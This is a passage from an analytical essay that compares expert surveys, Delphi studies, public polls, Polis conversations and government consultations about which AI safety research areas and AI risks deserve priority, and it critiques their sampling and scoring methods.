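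All six areas on interactions between multiple AI agents finished in the top 18. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a sign of growing concern, but one survey can't show growth, and each of the six was rated by at most seven people, all of whom had chosen that category. We also can't conclude much from another headline result, that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions. Respondents were rating areas in their own field, and anyone who gave none of them such scores would have been saying that none was worth $10 million.

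The three lowest-rated areas were all in deep-learning theory, which had four areas on the list. The study of how training algorithms search for a good solution scored lowest, at 4.67.

Evaluation and monitoring still rank well ahead of theory if we require at least five raters for each question instead of three, but the individual places are less stable. Only 42 areas remain, and four of the top five drop out. The fifth, monitoring of agents, moves into first place, ahead of detecting hidden abilities and three of the multi-agent areas. Deep-learning theory drops out too, but the new last places go to applications of control theory (8.04) and formal models of an agent's incentives (8.41), which ten or eleven people rated.

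Respondents also disagreed sharply about some areas, which the averages don't show. Twelve people rated building AI systems whose safety could be proved mathematically. The area ranked 45th, averaging 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but the variances of those ratings, 2.63 and 2.97, had the highest combined total of any area. On a five-point scale, variances that large mean that many people gave ratings near opposite ends. A funder who agrees with those who rated the area highly has no reason to be put off by its rank.

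The published shortlist of the 15 most promising areas wrongly includes two that miss the 4.0 cut-off on tractability, safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and understanding how LLMs reason (3.50). Exactly 15 areas pass on both importance and tractability, including two that the shortlist omits, communication between AI agents (16th overall) and designing AI that accommodates several value systems at once (19th). IAPS seems to have printed the top 15 by promise score instead. Understanding how LLMs reason also appears in IAPS's table of important areas that are hard to advance.

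IAPS left 29 areas out of the ranking because no more than two people had rated their importance or their tractability. These include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than LLMs, so the ranking contains nothing on auditing AI systems or preventing the concentration of power. It also omits tests of a model's ability to do AI research. The organizers had spread their invitations roughly evenly across the categories, so most specialists in some fields seem not to have replied. The definition of severe harm on the opening page may have put off people who work on bias or privacy, where the damage rarely comes as a single disaster. The omissions therefore aren't evidence that experts consider these areas unimportant.

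### What $10 million buys

The budget and the two-year horizon affect some areas far more than others. The table below compares areas' ranks by promise score with their ranks by importance alone, which someone with unlimited money and time would naturally use.

| Area | Importance | Place by importance | Tractability | Place by promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | joint 3rd | 2.75 | 44th |
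| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | joint 7th | 3.00 | 41st |
| Confidential computing (running models inside protected hardware) | 4.57 | joint 7th | 3.43 | 23rd |
| Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 4.50 | joint 11th | 3.25 | 31st |
| Methods and metrics for evaluating AI | 4.14 | joint 23rd | 4.20 | 14th |
| Double descent (why error can fall again as models keep growing) | 2.00 | joint 75th | 3.33 | 74th |

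Low tractability ratings reduce the promise scores of security work the most. If access control had scored 4.25 for tractability, as several kinds of evaluation did, its promise score would be 20.19, tied for third with tests for deception.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these security problems need larger and longer programs. For projects under $10 million and two years, the summary page for IAPS's *Expert Survey* recommends evaluations of dangerous capabilities, oversight tools and multi-agent work. For larger sums and two to five years, the full report recommends coordinated work on cybersecurity and infrastructure. The advice may well be right, but nobody asked the respondents what $100 million would achieve. A low tractability score could also mean that the problem is hard at any level of funding, or that $10 million would add little to what AI companies already spend on protecting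 their models.

A longer horizon would raise the ranking of learning theory much less. The raters thought $10 million would produce more progress on double descent than on securing the supply chain, but double descent came 74th because they doubted that understanding it would prevent severe harm.

Evaluation research may also have an advantage because the tractability statement specifies "measurable" progress within two years, and evaluation research produces measurements. Theorists might make equally large advances that nobody could measure by the deadline.

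### Earlier and later rankings

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they had hoped for more respondents. They ask readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many. They argue that the results are worth publishing because nobody had ranked these areas before. Earlier reviews described the research without ranking it, and earlier surveys asked experts about governance practices or about AI safety as a whole. Without a ranking, they argue, money and attention may go to the best-known laboratories and the prevailing approach, while less visible but more valuable work gets too little.

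Their claim to be first holds for a list this long and detailed, but other researchers had already run similar surveys on a smaller scale. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used a Delphi survey to set a research agenda for that field. Fifteen of the 32 experts they invited proposed questions and methods, and 12 then rated the resulting list from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The ratings averaged 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility, so these experts also considered the work more important than feasible. Because the experts proposed the items themselves, the list was less likely to omit something they cared about.

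In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report how promising about 125 alignment researchers found various research directions. The three work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment. Respondents rated evaluations and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, highest and theory lowest. IAPS got a similar result for evaluations and theory a year later, though probably from much the same community. Its finer list divided interpretability into separate areas. Checking whether interpretability methods work ranked 13th, while tracing the features and circuits inside a model ranked 60th.

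Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers favor evaluations and interpretability because those areas offer quick, tangible and prestigious progress, and warned that the field might be stuck at a local optimum. Berg and colleagues have an interest in saying so, since their own work falls into the unpopular group. But their respondents also doubted that existing research was on track to solve alignment, which is hard to reconcile with treating their favorite areas as the best plan available.

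IAPS considered keeping its survey permanently open and up to date, partly because reasoning models had already raised new problems by the time it published. No second edition seems to have appeared. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reported a much larger expert study, which covered risks rather than research areas. In a three-round Delphi, 272 experts rated 24 risks for probability and severity, among other things. They didn't judge possible remedies, so the paper includes a proposal for a separate Delphi on how effective and tractable those are.

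The nearest thing to a repeat covers only security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, most of them from RAND and the AI security company Irregular, drew up 68 possible projects with the help of outside experts. Fourteen people at a workshop rated how important each project was, and seven others rated how much effort it would take. The researchers then searched for work already under way and calculated

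cost-effectiveness = mean importance / (mean effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, on the assumption that all projects with the same aim contribute equally. IAPS had no such term for crowding, but it asked about *additional* money, so its respondents may have taken existing work into account.

Confidential computing came fourth for importance and had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores. Two panels using different methods therefore agreed that this work matters a lot and that a small budget would achieve little. The importance and cost-effectiveness rankings of security projects had little in common. By the published scores, only one project, on auditing the security of AI companies, was in the top ten for both. Gekker and colleagues count two, but they rank the other eleventh for importance.

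Their importance scores are about as sensitive to small changes in the answers as IAPS's. They converted the answers 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the raters. If all 14 people rated a project, one person switching from 4 to 5 would raise its average by 6.4 points, more than the gap between first and fifth place. Irregular also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells red-teaming (simulated attacks) and auditing, and projects on both ranked in the top three for cost-effectiveness. The company's authors disclosed this interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to consider it.

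Effort and crowding also largely decide how the formula ranks the 20 projects, because importance varies by a factor of about five and cost-effectiveness by a factor of more than 100. The most cost-effective project, an online hub for security guidance, is the least important of the 20. An area of low importance could hardly come first by IAPS's promise score. With an importance of 2 and a perfect 5 for tractability, it would score 10 and rank 64th.

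## Asking AI researchers and safety specialists where effort should go

Many of the areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked had only three or four raters. Surveys of a whole profession reach hundreds or thousands of people, but their questions have to be broader, and most respondents don't specialize in safety.

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, its president from 2022 to 2025, invited 24 experienced researchers to describe where the field was heading. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, they chose 17 topics and wrote a chapter on each. The topics, listed in *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025), range from reasoning and hardware to AGI and geopolitics.

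The society also surveyed its community, and 475 people responded (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds worked mainly in academia, 53% were in North America and a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and each topic had its own questions, so the results don't rank the 17 topics. The percentages for each topic describe only the people who chose it.

Just over 55% of respondents picked reasoning, 31% picked embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), and 36% picked the gap between AI's image and its abilities, according to the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The chapter on ethics and safety doesn't give this figure, but nearly all its percentages, such as 58.75%, 49.38% and 71.88%, correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160, which would be about a third of the sample.

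Respondents tend to answer questions on the topics they work on. Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. They make up about 23% of the 475 respondents, and the views of those who skipped the topic are unknown. The embodied AI chapter warns about this bias. The reasoning chapter is less careful, and concludes from about half the sample that the AAAI community "appears to strongly agree" on the importance of reasoning.

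Among respondents, 75% counted misinformation among the most pressing ethics and safety challenges, 59% privacy and 49% responsibility. To make AI safer, 74% supported education, 72% technical research and 61% regulation. Respondents could evidently support several of these approaches, so the figures show that all three are popular but give little indication of which should come first. The chapter also describes a long-standing split between researchers who work on present harms, such as discrimination, and those who worry about losing control of future systems. A small majority (56%) wanted the two communities to coordinate better.

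### What AAAI respondents thought about AGI

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) quotes the two best-known survey results on AGI. 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it, and 77% put designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", which the other 23% preferred.

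If between 31% and 55% of respondents answered the AGI questions, as with the topics above, these percentages are based on roughly 150 to 260 people. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the first result more broadly, as the belief of more than three-quarters of researchers.

The second result is hard to use as a guide to priorities, because the two options don't exclude each other. Someone who wants companies to build AGI if the benefits justify the risks could choose either, and few people would say they prefer an unacceptable risk. Respondents may also have had different goals in mind. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Rossi says that people mean different things by AGI, and that if it implies replacing people, AI should augment human intelligence instead.

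The result on scaling is partly a forecast, and AI has since advanced faster than many specialists expected. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI has already solved several such problems.

This doesn't quite refute the view of the 76%. Proving theorems is a narrower achievement than matching people at nearly everything, and respondents may not have counted later training methods as scaling up the approaches of 2024. In the reasoning chapter, 62% estimated that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. They could point out that some AI systems now use formal logic to check their proofs. Still, pessimism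 about scaling looks much less secure than it did in March 2025. Some academics now ask whether AGI is already here. Johnson describes how four at the University of California, San Diego, debated the question for a year and then wrote a comment on it for *Nature*.

Some of the panel's research priorities depend less on such forecasts. In the reasoning chapter, the panel calls for guarantees that an AI system's conclusions are correct, especially when the system acts on its own. That need grows as systems become more capable, regardless of which method makes them more capable.

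### An open question to 4,260 researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London thought earlier surveys had relied too much on predictions. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI-related papers. About 7.6% started the questionnaire, and the team analyzed 4,260 completed questionnaires. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

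O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%. They present this result as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term and speculative risks.

The 3% figure for existential risk is low partly because O'Donovan and colleagues counted related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the safety category was that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12%, more than malicious use. The share of answers in at least one of them is probably a little lower, since an answer could fall into up to three categories. O'Donovan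 and colleagues did combine four categories about how people use AI, and reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one. Fears about losing control of AI would still be well behind that if combined, but they look less marginal than they do at 3%.

Respondents' worries also varied with their beliefs about AGI. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype worried 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed.

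Worries also differ from research priorities, since a person can fear unemployment most and still think economists already study it enough. O'Donovan and colleagues came closer to measuring priorities by asking how governments should change AI funding in various areas. Respondents clearly favored health care and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. These are areas where people apply AI, so the answers don't help choose between, say, two ways of testing a model. A majority also thought that the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities.

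### More priority for safety, but for which safety research?

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how much priority AI safety research should get, with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more". In 2016, 49% of 167 respondents chose "more" or "much more". Grace and colleagues report that the share rose to 68% of 263 respondents in 2022 and 70% of 1,329 in 2023. The 2023 figure appears to be the latest.

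By the usual formula, the 95% margins of error are about 8, 6 and 2 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise from 2016 to 2022. The further two-point rise in 2023 could easily be noise. The organizers also contacted researchers from more journals and conferences in 2023 than in 2022, though respondents from the original two conferences answered much like the rest.

The middle answer was "about the same", so respondents were judging safety research against what already existed. If the field grew between 2016 and 2023, people who wanted a fixed amount of safety research should have become less likely to answer "more". Instead, a larger share answered "more" in 2023, which suggests that the amount of safety research researchers wanted grew faster than the amount being done.

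Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president and a member of the 2025 panel, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for the probability of human extinction in these surveys promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. His objection doesn't apply to the question about priority, which doesn't mention extinction. A person can want more safety research because of ordinary AI failures in cars or hospitals.

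The 70% is of little use for choosing projects because safety research includes work on bias, on security and on keeping control of superhuman systems. Two people who both answer "much more" may each think the other's work is a waste of money. If the 70% divided evenly among ten research directions, each would have the support of 7% of respondents. Respondents also did not have to say what should get less, which made it easy to agree. Agreement was similarly easy in *Towards best practices in AGI safety*, where the experts on average approved of all 50 proposals put to them. Few respondents had studied the subject closely, either. In the AI Impacts surveys, only about 10% said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI.

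### Safety specialists at a closed summit

Safety specialists, who have thought extensively about where effort should go, also disagree. In February 2026, organizers surveyed people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a closed meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Half of them saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, which the organizers defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

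Respondents then said whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. "Better futures" (improving how things go if humanity survives) averaged +0.51. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI systems, the risk most associated with this community, averaged −0.14. One respondent considered all the problems extremely important and had answered mainly by how neglected each one seemed.

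Within that last average, respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward less. If enough respondents have come to expect AGI sooner since February, the average may now be positive.

The organizers also asked which of 14 sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and let people choose up to three. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often. Technical safety research ranked tenth, with 15%. Respondents may still consider it essential, since the question was only about where significantly more resources should go.

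A critic pointed out that people could read the question about problems in two ways. Some may have wanted to expand work on every problem, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and so had to mark one problem down for each one they marked up. A person who gives every problem +1 raises all the averages equally, so the order stays the same but the zero point loses its meaning. The −0.14 is therefore good evidence that misaligned AI ranked below the other two problems, but weak evidence that the group wanted to cut work on it.

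The same critic objected more strongly to how the organizers chose and briefed the attendees. The organizers invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, asked them to read memos by prominent members of that circle, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the circle represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk. Another commenter noted that people who expect AGI much later, or who study present harms under the name of AI ethics, are unlikely to go to such a summit.

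In reply, the organizers said that a focus on existential risk was fair for an event on that subject. They acknowledged that the agenda and several popular memos had stressed the danger of people seizing power with AI. But they said that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of priming, and the organizers could check it by comparing early and late responses. It does little to address selection bias, and the organizers had themselves warned that the sample probably leaned toward people who already thought these risks deserved dedicated work.

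### Seventeen interviews

In an earlier series of interviews, 17 AI safety specialists explained what the field should try to achieve. When asked how it might prevent a catastrophe, eight stressed technical solutions and seven stressed regulation, though two others were unenthusiastic about regulation. Six named interpretability as the research direction that would reduce existential risk the most, while two argued against it. Four favored testing models' behavior from the outside, and four favored research to help govern AI. Interpretability and evaluations had also ranked highest in Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop's survey of alignment researchers.

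The interviewer noted that these counts are minimums, because the conversations didn't cover every theme with every person. The interviewees' reasons are more useful than the counts. Evan Hubinger thought interpretability was essential because outside tests can never completely rule out that a model is deceiving its makers. Ajeya Cotra wanted relatively more effort on outside tests because, she argued, they already worked fairly well and a breakthrough in interpretability might not come in time. Their disagreement depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive and how much certainty people will need about them, which a vote between the two directions would not have recorded.

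### MIT's ranking of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the largest recent attempt to rank AI dangers, a three-round Delphi survey that researchers at MIT and elsewhere ran from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. The researchers or other participants invited 826 people, of whom 163 took part. Most of the rest presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, and the researchers acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

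The list of 24 risks came from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, far more than in the IAPS ranking. Between rounds, the experts saw the full distribution of ratings and the reasons behind them.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The expert did this twice, first assuming no new measures against AI risks and then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity without new measures.

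| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

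The five risks have nearly the same mean severity. They differ more in their chance of catastrophe, though the intervals overlap. The two measures give different results because the mean treats every step on the scale as equal. A risk that experts are sure will cause "severe" harm (4) has a mean of 4, and so does one to which they give even odds of "substantial" harm (3) and catastrophe (5). But substantial harm could mean a single casualty, while catastrophe means over a million deaths, so few people would consider the two risks equally urgent.

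The probabilities also need careful interpretation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's web page, says that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The paper describes these numbers as averages of what experts believe, and adds that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. A loss of $100 billion is also a much lower bar for catastrophe than a million deaths. The researchers first set the bar at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that each year.

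All the experts, whatever their specialty, also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Relying on AI too much or using it unsafely came eighth on this list, but 20th for severity among the people who knew the subject. Here too, the ranking depends on how the list divides the risks. False information, disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared reality are separate entries, and a single combined entry might have come first.

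Even a perfect ranking of risks would not be a ranking of research. How much a project reduces a risk depends on the size of the risk and on the share of it that the project can remove:

reduction in risk = size of the risk × share removed

Suppose one project would remove a hundredth of the catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities, and another that costs the same would remove a twentieth of the risk from false information. Given the experts' probabilities, the first would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points and the second by about 0.6, even though false information is the smaller risk.

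The experts' two scenarios give a rough idea of which risks effort would reduce. Pragmatic measures cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, a larger proportional drop than for dangerous capabilities or weapons. But each expert had to imagine what the measures would be. The researchers also point out that larger risks have more room to fall, so they can't tell how much of the drop reflects tractability.

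Risks and research areas don't match one to one, either. Better tests of what a model can do would help with dangerous capabilities, weapons and misaligned AI, so the tests might deserve first place even if none of those risks did. For competitive dynamics, the main obstacle may be getting rival companies and governments to agree, and more research might do little to change that. The paper suggests that restricting deployment or pausing development may be a better response if experts consider a risk catastrophic but see no way to reduce it. The web page says that "experts point to" stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. The panel rated who should be responsible for each risk, but nobody asked it which of these measures would work.

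## Asking the general public

MIT's researchers counted a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as equally catastrophic. AI experts have no special authority to say whether these are equally bad, because that is not a technical question. Pollsters, civic groups and governments have asked other people about advanced AI, mostly by polling a representative sample, letting participants vote on each other's statements, or publishing a call for comment and reading the responses.

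### Polls of representative samples

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It weighted the sample to match the population and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute put the resulting slides, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), on its website. The slides don't name the client, but the institute probably paid for the survey. If so, it had a stake in the answers, since in 2023 it had called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

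Respondents first read a description of "Expert-level AI", autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to most definitions of AGI. They then judged whether each of seven benefits was a good reason to develop it, and whether each of six risks was a good reason not to. Agreement on the benefits ranged from 83% for curing diseases to 57% for creating new institutions for cooperation. Agreement on the risks varied much less, from 64% for systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways to 59% for systems improving themselves without human permission, with mass unemployment at 61%. The results show that most Americans find each of the six risks serious, but not which one they would tackle first.

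The policy questions have a similar problem. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. So at least a third supported both policies, which a government could hardly carry out at once.

Respondents also read about "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They read that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have made them more cautious. Of the adults polled, 30% wanted superhuman AI never developed, and about a third would allow it only after someone has confirmed that it is safe and controllable. Together, the two groups made up 64%. Nobody yet knows how to confirm this, so the latter group is in effect asking for research, although the poll didn't ask about research.

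In the slides' summary, just under one in ten respondents would let companies develop expert-level AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible, but later pages put the share at 17%.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data, helped run a comparable survey of 3,513 UK residents in November 2024. The survey was part of a project funded by UK Research and Innovation, the national public research funder. The institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) presents the survey as a way to understand how people perceive AI's risks and what would earn their trust. These questions concern worries and policy, not which research should come first.

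### How Polis sorts people and statements

On Polis, an open-source platform that became known through a consultation on regulating Uber in Taiwan, participants write many of the statements they vote on, whereas in a poll the pollster writes the questions. Each participant sees one short statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can submit a new one for others to vote on.

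The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. In this invented example, 1 means agree, −1 disagree and 0 pass.

| | Pause training of stronger models | Let outside researchers test models | Spend more on medical AI than on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Chen | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dina | 1 | −1 | not seen |
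| Eli | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fay | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gus | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Polis first fills in the missing votes. If it used the average of the other votes, Dina would get −0.33 for the third statement, a mild disagreement that she never expressed. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that this may be democratically questionable, because it attributes to people attitudes they did not state.

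The software then places everyone on a flat map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the votes differ most. To find groups, it picks a few centers, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries different numbers of groups, from two to at most five, and reports one of the resulting groupings. Here the natural result is two groups, with Fay and Gus in one and the remaining five people in the other.

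Finally, each statement gets a score for support across groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by the non-profit behind Polis, describes how to calculate a value for every group and multiply the values together:

value for one group = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the value close to a half when a group has cast few votes. The pause gets 6/7 from the larger group and 1/4 from the smaller, so its score is 6/7 × 1/4 = 0.21. Outside testing gets 4/7 × 3/4 = 0.43. Five of the seven people agreed with each statement, but testing scores twice as high as the pause because it has support in both groups. The project designed the score this way so that a large group can't simply outvote a small one.

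The result depends heavily on how the software divides voters into groups. If it had put Fay with Ana, Ben and Chen, and Gus with Dina and Eli, the same votes would give the pause 0.40 and outside testing 0.33, reversing their order. Nobody would group these seven people that way, but the groups in real conversations are less clear. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 conversations with at least 100 voters and recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 of them. In 42 of those 112, the recalculated number differed from the one Polis had reported. One reason is that Polis starts each update from the previous grouping, so the order in which votes arrive affects the outcome. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated numbers are better, but recommends that organizers run their own analysis after voting closes.

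Scores also depend on the number of groups. If 70% of every group supports a statement, it scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable.

A high score is easier to get than it looks, because most statements on Polis are popular. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. The software may contribute to this. It is designed to show some statements more often than others, and after ten votes a statement that everyone likes gets 121 times the weight of one that everyone dislikes, if the two divide the groups equally. (A bug removed these weights between March 2025 and July 2026, and every statement had the same chance of appearing.)

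### Polis conversations about AI

An early Polis conversation about AGI took place around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss AI risk. It is mostly of historical interest, and the voters were hardly the general public. Anyone could add statements, according to the invitation, *LessWrong Poll on AGI*. Over about a month, 74 people cast 2,095 votes on 55 statements, or about 28 votes each.

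The statement closest to a research priority was that there should be a bigger focus on technical research. According to *Poll results on AGI*, 64% agreed and 30% passed, so at most about 6% disagreed. Like the AI Impacts question about safety research, the statement didn't specify which research should get more focus or what should get less.

Polis divided 70 of the voters into two groups. In one, 90% put the chance of AGI before 2040 above 50%, and 79% put the chance of an AI takeover above 15%. The other group expected AGI later and thought it less dangerous. For part of the voting there was also a third group, which expected AGI soon but not much danger. It may have disappeared because the mix of voters changed, or just because of the instability that Gelauff later measured.

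A year later, OpenAI paid for a more ambitious attempt to set an agenda. Chatham House, a British think tank, worked with the Taiwanese civic-technology community vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (*Recursive Public*, 2023) recruited 528 people internationally, 327 through a youth network, and 212 in Taiwan. They used social media, newsletters and personal contacts, and didn't aim for a representative sample. About half of the international group lived in Britain, and about half worked in or around AI.

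The international group voted on priorities for governing AI. Of 389 statements, 307 had at least 70% agreement and 171 had at least 90%. This was a remarkable amount of agreement, but 307 statements are too many to be a useful list of priorities. Some of the popular statements are also in tension with each other. Participants agreed by 42 votes to 4 that there should be less discussion of how to "moralise" AI, but they also supported statements that regulation should reflect a range of moral traditions.

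Agreement fell when the question became more specific. When the youth group discussed whether an AI system should change its answers on matters such as women's rights to suit local laws and cultures, only 2 of 51 statements got 70% agreement. This was a different group, so the topic may not explain the whole difference, but Devine and colleagues saw the same pattern in other work, where people agree that AI should be transparent and fair but disagree about what a particular system should do. Research priorities are specific in the same way, so agreement on broad aims may not help much in choosing between projects.

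Dale, Narayanan and Megill, in *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, tried to combine Polis with a representative sample. They recruited over 1,000 Americans with quotas for characteristics such as gender, race and region, though Democrats were slightly overrepresented and people aged 18 to 24 slightly underrepresented. Their slides don't list a funder, and Megill co-founded Polis. Participants added about 1,000 statements to the organizers' 150 or so, not counting another 300 that moderators removed. Each participant voted on an average of 77 statements, less than a tenth of the total, so most of the vote table was blank.

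Participants identified privacy and surveillance as the most important topic, followed by regulation and accountability, deepfakes and misinformation, job losses, and education. Polis found a group of 773 people who wanted more regulation of every kind, and a group of 273, more often Republican, who were more optimistic about AI and a bit more worried about government overreach. Both groups wanted social media to label AI-generated posts and children to learn critical thinking before they use AI. The score gives each group equal weight, so the smaller group could block a statement as easily as the larger one.

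These again mostly concern worries and policies. The nearest example of questions about research comes from specialists. *Participatory Governance for AGI Societal Impact* describes a Polis survey on the future of FAccT, a large AI-ethics conference, and of its research field. The organizers collected the first statements at a workshop, then opened the survey online.

The Millennium Project launched its own Polis platform in November 2025, according to its *2025 Planning Meeting*. It uses the platform to ask about AGI governance, from licensing to global institutions, but doesn't seem to have published any results.

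### Open calls for comment

Governments have asked the public about research more directly. On 29 April 2025 the US government requested comments on a new plan for federal AI research and gave people a month to reply. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) asked which research needs the government should prioritize over the next three to five years, especially those that companies were unlikely to address. Each person or institution could send one signed reply of up to ten pages.

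The notice also suggested answers. It set the goal of making the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI and listed a dozen example areas, including new hardware, AI for scientific discovery and the mathematical foundations of AI. It mentioned research on "standards, security and reliability" but did not name AGI or AI safety.

NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, a page run by the government's coordination office for computing research, has 333 replies. The office removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions but didn't tally the rest on the page, so finding out what respondents prioritized means reading them. Even a tally would give a company's ten pages the same weight as a citizen's one paragraph.

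Canada got far more replies in October 2025, when it asked the public to help shape its AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organizations gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, or fewer than six each on average, according to the official summary by Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Anyone could take part, and nobody knows how many answers a chatbot wrote.

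Four questions were about research and talent. One was how Canada could "retain and grow its AI research edge" and which promising areas it should focus on. The others were about cooperation between universities, industry, government and defence, keeping research competitive and ethical, and attracting talent. Respondents who thought Canada should do less AI research had to reject the premise of these questions.

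The department used AI models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to identify themes in the replies and sort the answers into categories, and officials checked the results at several stages. The target was to categorize at least 90% of answers correctly. If the system only just met that target, roughly 6,000 answers may have been miscategorized. The department also took some of the summary's wording directly from the models' output.

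In the summary, respondents call for a national talent strategy, laboratories to test AI systems, and research "missions" tied to public needs, above all in areas of Canadian strength such as health, culture and design. The summary gives no figures for how many people wanted any of these. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa welcomed the department's openness about using AI. *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, argued that the method would not easily pass scientific peer review and could damage the public trust the strategy was supposed to build.

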